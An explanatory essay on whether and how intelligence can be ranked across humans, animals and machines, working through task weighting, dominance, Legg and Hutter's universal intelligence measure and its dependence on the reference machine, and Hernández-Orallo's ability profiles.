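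Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, provide a better-studied case. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program will give it an absurd label. Marcus and other critics take this as evidence that such programs have only a superficial grasp of what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions lead humans to make ridiculous mistakes too, but we don't take these as proof that we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor one brilliant result, such as a high IQ score, shows whether a machine has general intelligence.

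This seems right about single results, but if a machine fails in hundreds of unrelated ways, calling its intelligence strange doesn't make the failures count for less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel limit their claim to failures on one task or a small range of tasks.

Their argument also depends on how strongly different abilities correlate. If everyone who was good at one task was good at all the others, the weights would hardly matter, because every plausible formula would produce the same ranking. In people, abilities correlate to some extent. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, and that scores are stable and predict academic performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more sceptical, but their main reply is that a correlation within one species is no evidence about other kinds of mind.

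The same thing happens with size. Tall people tend to be heavy, so we can usually call one person bigger than another without saying what we mean. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus, but the hippopotamus is heavier. Which one is bigger depends on whether you mean height or weight, and the correlation between the two in humans doesn't settle it.

### What the weights do

Suppose that agents A and B attempt three tasks, each marked out of 10. A scores 9, 2 and 5, and B scores 4, 8 and 5. To get an overall score, multiply each mark by the weight of its task and add up the results. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A gets 5.4 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 6.8. The other totals follow in the same way:

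| Weights for the three tasks | A (9, 2, 5) | B (4, 8, 5) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.0 | A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 4.0 | 6.6 | B |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5.3 | 5.7 | B |

Neither agent changed between the rows. A leads by 5 marks on the first task and trails by 6 on the second, so A has the higher weighted total whenever the first task's weight is more than 1.2 times the second's.

Even equal weights can favour one mind, because the averages depend on how the examiner divides up the tasks. Suppose the first task is arithmetic, and the examiner splits it into addition and multiplication. A scores 9 on both and B scores 4 on both. With four equally weighted tasks, A now averages 6.25 and B 5.25, so A has overtaken B although neither's abilities have changed. This is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the list of tasks as well as to the weights.

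Sometimes the weights don't matter. Agent C scores 9, 8 and 6, so it does at least as well as A and B on every task and better on at least one. If every task has some weight, C ranks above both whatever the weights are. Economists and mathematicians call this *dominance*. It doesn't require the marks for different tasks to be comparable, because it depends only on who did better on each task.

Dominance leaves many pairs of minds unranked, and it becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows, because a single exception rules it out. Humans don't dominate squirrels if squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their food, as the egg-caching game suggests.

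People can often agree on a ranking by agreeing on a range of weights instead of exact ones. If everyone accepts that the first task is at least twice as important as the second, A ranks above B, even if they disagree about whether it is two or ten times as important. If some think the second task matters more, there is no ranking they all have reason to accept.

### The most ambitious single scale

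A bold way to weight performance in different areas is to set the weights mathematically, as Legg and Hutter do. They call the weighting problem "fundamental" even for tests of humans, since different cultures emphasise different abilities. They also wanted an absolute measure, because an IQ score only compares a person with a group, and a group of machines would change every time somebody built a better machine.

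They take an informal definition much like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game. It responds to each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward.
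- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results for every environment that a computer could produce, as long as its total reward stays within the limit.
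- Υ (upsilon) is the final score, the agent's *universal intelligence*.

If one environment needs a 3-bit program and another needs a 5-bit one, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. (Real programs are much longer.) An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second gets 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, from the two together.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Human intelligence tests rely on it too. In Raven's progressive matrices, a test made of shapes, the right answer is the one that continues the simplest pattern. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on that test and under Legg and Hutter's formula.

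The measure has advantages over any list of tests a committee might draw up. It includes every computable environment, so it leaves out nobody's speciality. It relies on rewards instead of instructions, so in principle it applies to a rat, a person or a program. It also gives a chess program the low score that most people think it deserves, because chess is only one environment, with a tiny weight. If the shortest program specifying the chess environment were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight smaller than 1 in 10^300.

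That last advantage is also a problem, because an agent's score comes almost entirely from very simple environments. Almost everything people care about, from holding a conversation to treating an infection, takes place in environments far more complicated than chess, so success at any of it adds practically nothing to the score. A defender can answer that the simple environments test learning in its purest form, and that a good general learner will cope with the complicated ones too. That may be true, but it is an assumption about how abilities go together, which is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel question.

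Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation in 2011. They tested learning programs on randomly generated environments written in a very small programming language.

### Which computer counts?

Whether an environment is simple depends on the reference machine. A computer with a built-in command for drawing mazes needs only a very short program to produce a maze, while another computer has to build one from scratch. Suppose that on Machine 1 a maze takes 3 bits and a guessing game takes 5, and that on Machine 2 it is the other way round. Two agents then swap places:

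| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the game | Score on Machine 1 | Score on Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.109 |

For many purposes, mathematicians can ignore the choice of machine. Any general-purpose computer can run a translator for another, so switching machines changes a thing's complexity by at most the length of the translator. If a file takes a billion bits to describe, another hundred won't matter. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The environments with the shortest programs count most, and for them a hundred bits is a large difference.

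In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any agent a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the highest score any agent can achieve. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

A made-up example shows how an idiotic agent could outscore a far more capable one. The agent has two buttons and always presses the left one. On the rigged machine, the shortest program is one bit long. It produces an environment that gives the full reward after a hundred presses of the left button, but nothing to an agent that has pressed the right one. Every other program has to start with ten extra bits. The left-presser scores at least 0.5. Any agent that presses the right button even once in its first hundred moves scores less than 0.001, however well it does in every other environment.

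Nobody would choose that machine in good faith, and a defender of universal intelligence can insist on one that is simple and wasn't built with a particular agent in mind. But measuring how simple a machine is requires another machine. This problem may be less serious in practice than it looks in theory, because an experimenter could run the test with several ordinary programming languages. If one agent did better in all of them, that would be worth knowing, as it is when one agent beats another under every set of weights that anyone seriously proposes.

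### Measuring abilities one at a time

José Hernández-Orallo, who had studied Turing tests between programs, worked with colleagues on a less ambitious alternative called *universal psychometrics*. Psychometrics measures mental abilities, usually in people. Hernández-Orallo explains in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) that the universal kind is meant to cover humans, other animals, machines, and mixtures or groups of these.

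The tester keeps the task the same but adapts its presentation to each agent. A memory test might use smells for a rat, pictures for a chimpanzee and text for a language model, with rewards that motivate each one and enough time for each to respond. The elephant researchers attempted this by bringing the mirror within reach, but the students who played Ayumu's game without practice did not get a test adapted to them.

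The tester also needs to grade tasks by difficulty without relying on how many humans fail at them. Hernández-Orallo grades each task by the complexity of its simplest adequate solution. The tester sets tasks of increasing difficulty and records how often the agent succeeds at each level. If an animal's success rates over six levels are 100%, 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0%, its capacity for that ability is the sum of those rates, or 3.5 levels. Another agent might reach 5 levels in the same ability and only 2 in a different one.

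The result is a profile with a separate measurement for each ability. It keeps information that a single score loses, so we can say that Ayumu is better than a student at one thing and worse at another without deciding which is better overall. But the profile still depends on some arbitrary choices. The tester has to decide where one ability ends and the next begins, and the complexity of a solution depends on the language used to write it down.

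An early experiment by the same group shows how hard it is to find tasks that are both fair and informative. *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011) tested people and a simple program in small, abstract environments based on ideas like Legg and Hutter's. The program, which used a standard learning method called Q-learning, did about as well as the people, but hardly anyone would conclude that it was as intelligent as they were. The environments gave people no chance to use language or most of what they knew about the world. This made the test fair to the program but left out much of what makes people intelligent.

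### Humans and squirrels again

Despite these difficulties, we can still reasonably say that humans are more intelligent than squirrels. Suppose we list 100 tasks that both species could attempt, and humans do better on 95 of them and squirrels on 5, always by the same margin. If the tasks are weighted equally, humans win easily. For squirrels to win, their five tasks would need more than half the total weight, instead of the 5% that equal weighting gives them. Someone could choose those weights, but they would be measuring how good an animal is at the things squirrels do well.

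A critic can object that humans wrote the list. A squirrel's list might contain hundreds of entries about jumping between branches and only one for everything that people do with words. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that humans can succeed in only a narrow range of places, and that almost all our plans quickly fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky.

But people have been to the deep sea and the sky, in submarines and aeroplanes they built because their bodies couldn't cope there. If general intelligence means achieving many kinds of goals in many kinds of circumstances, an animal that keeps finding ways to manage in new circumstances has more of it, whether or not anyone is fond of human pastimes. A squirrel's hundreds of jumps all draw on much the same few skills, so each extra jump adds little to the range of what it can do.

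A rough ranking of humans above squirrels holds for a very wide range of weights we might give different abilities. A ranking of humans and a large language model depends much more on the weights, because each does far better than the other at many things people value. The model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about almost any subject in seconds, while a person can look after a toddler, repair a gutter, and remember what a friend was worried about last spring.

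Someone choosing between two unlike minds can usually weight their abilities according to the job. A publisher who needs a rough translation of a manual by lunchtime can give nearly all the weight to speed and knowledge of languages, while a parent who needs a babysitter can give these almost none. The publisher and the parent can therefore rank the same two candidates in opposite orders without disagreeing about any fact.
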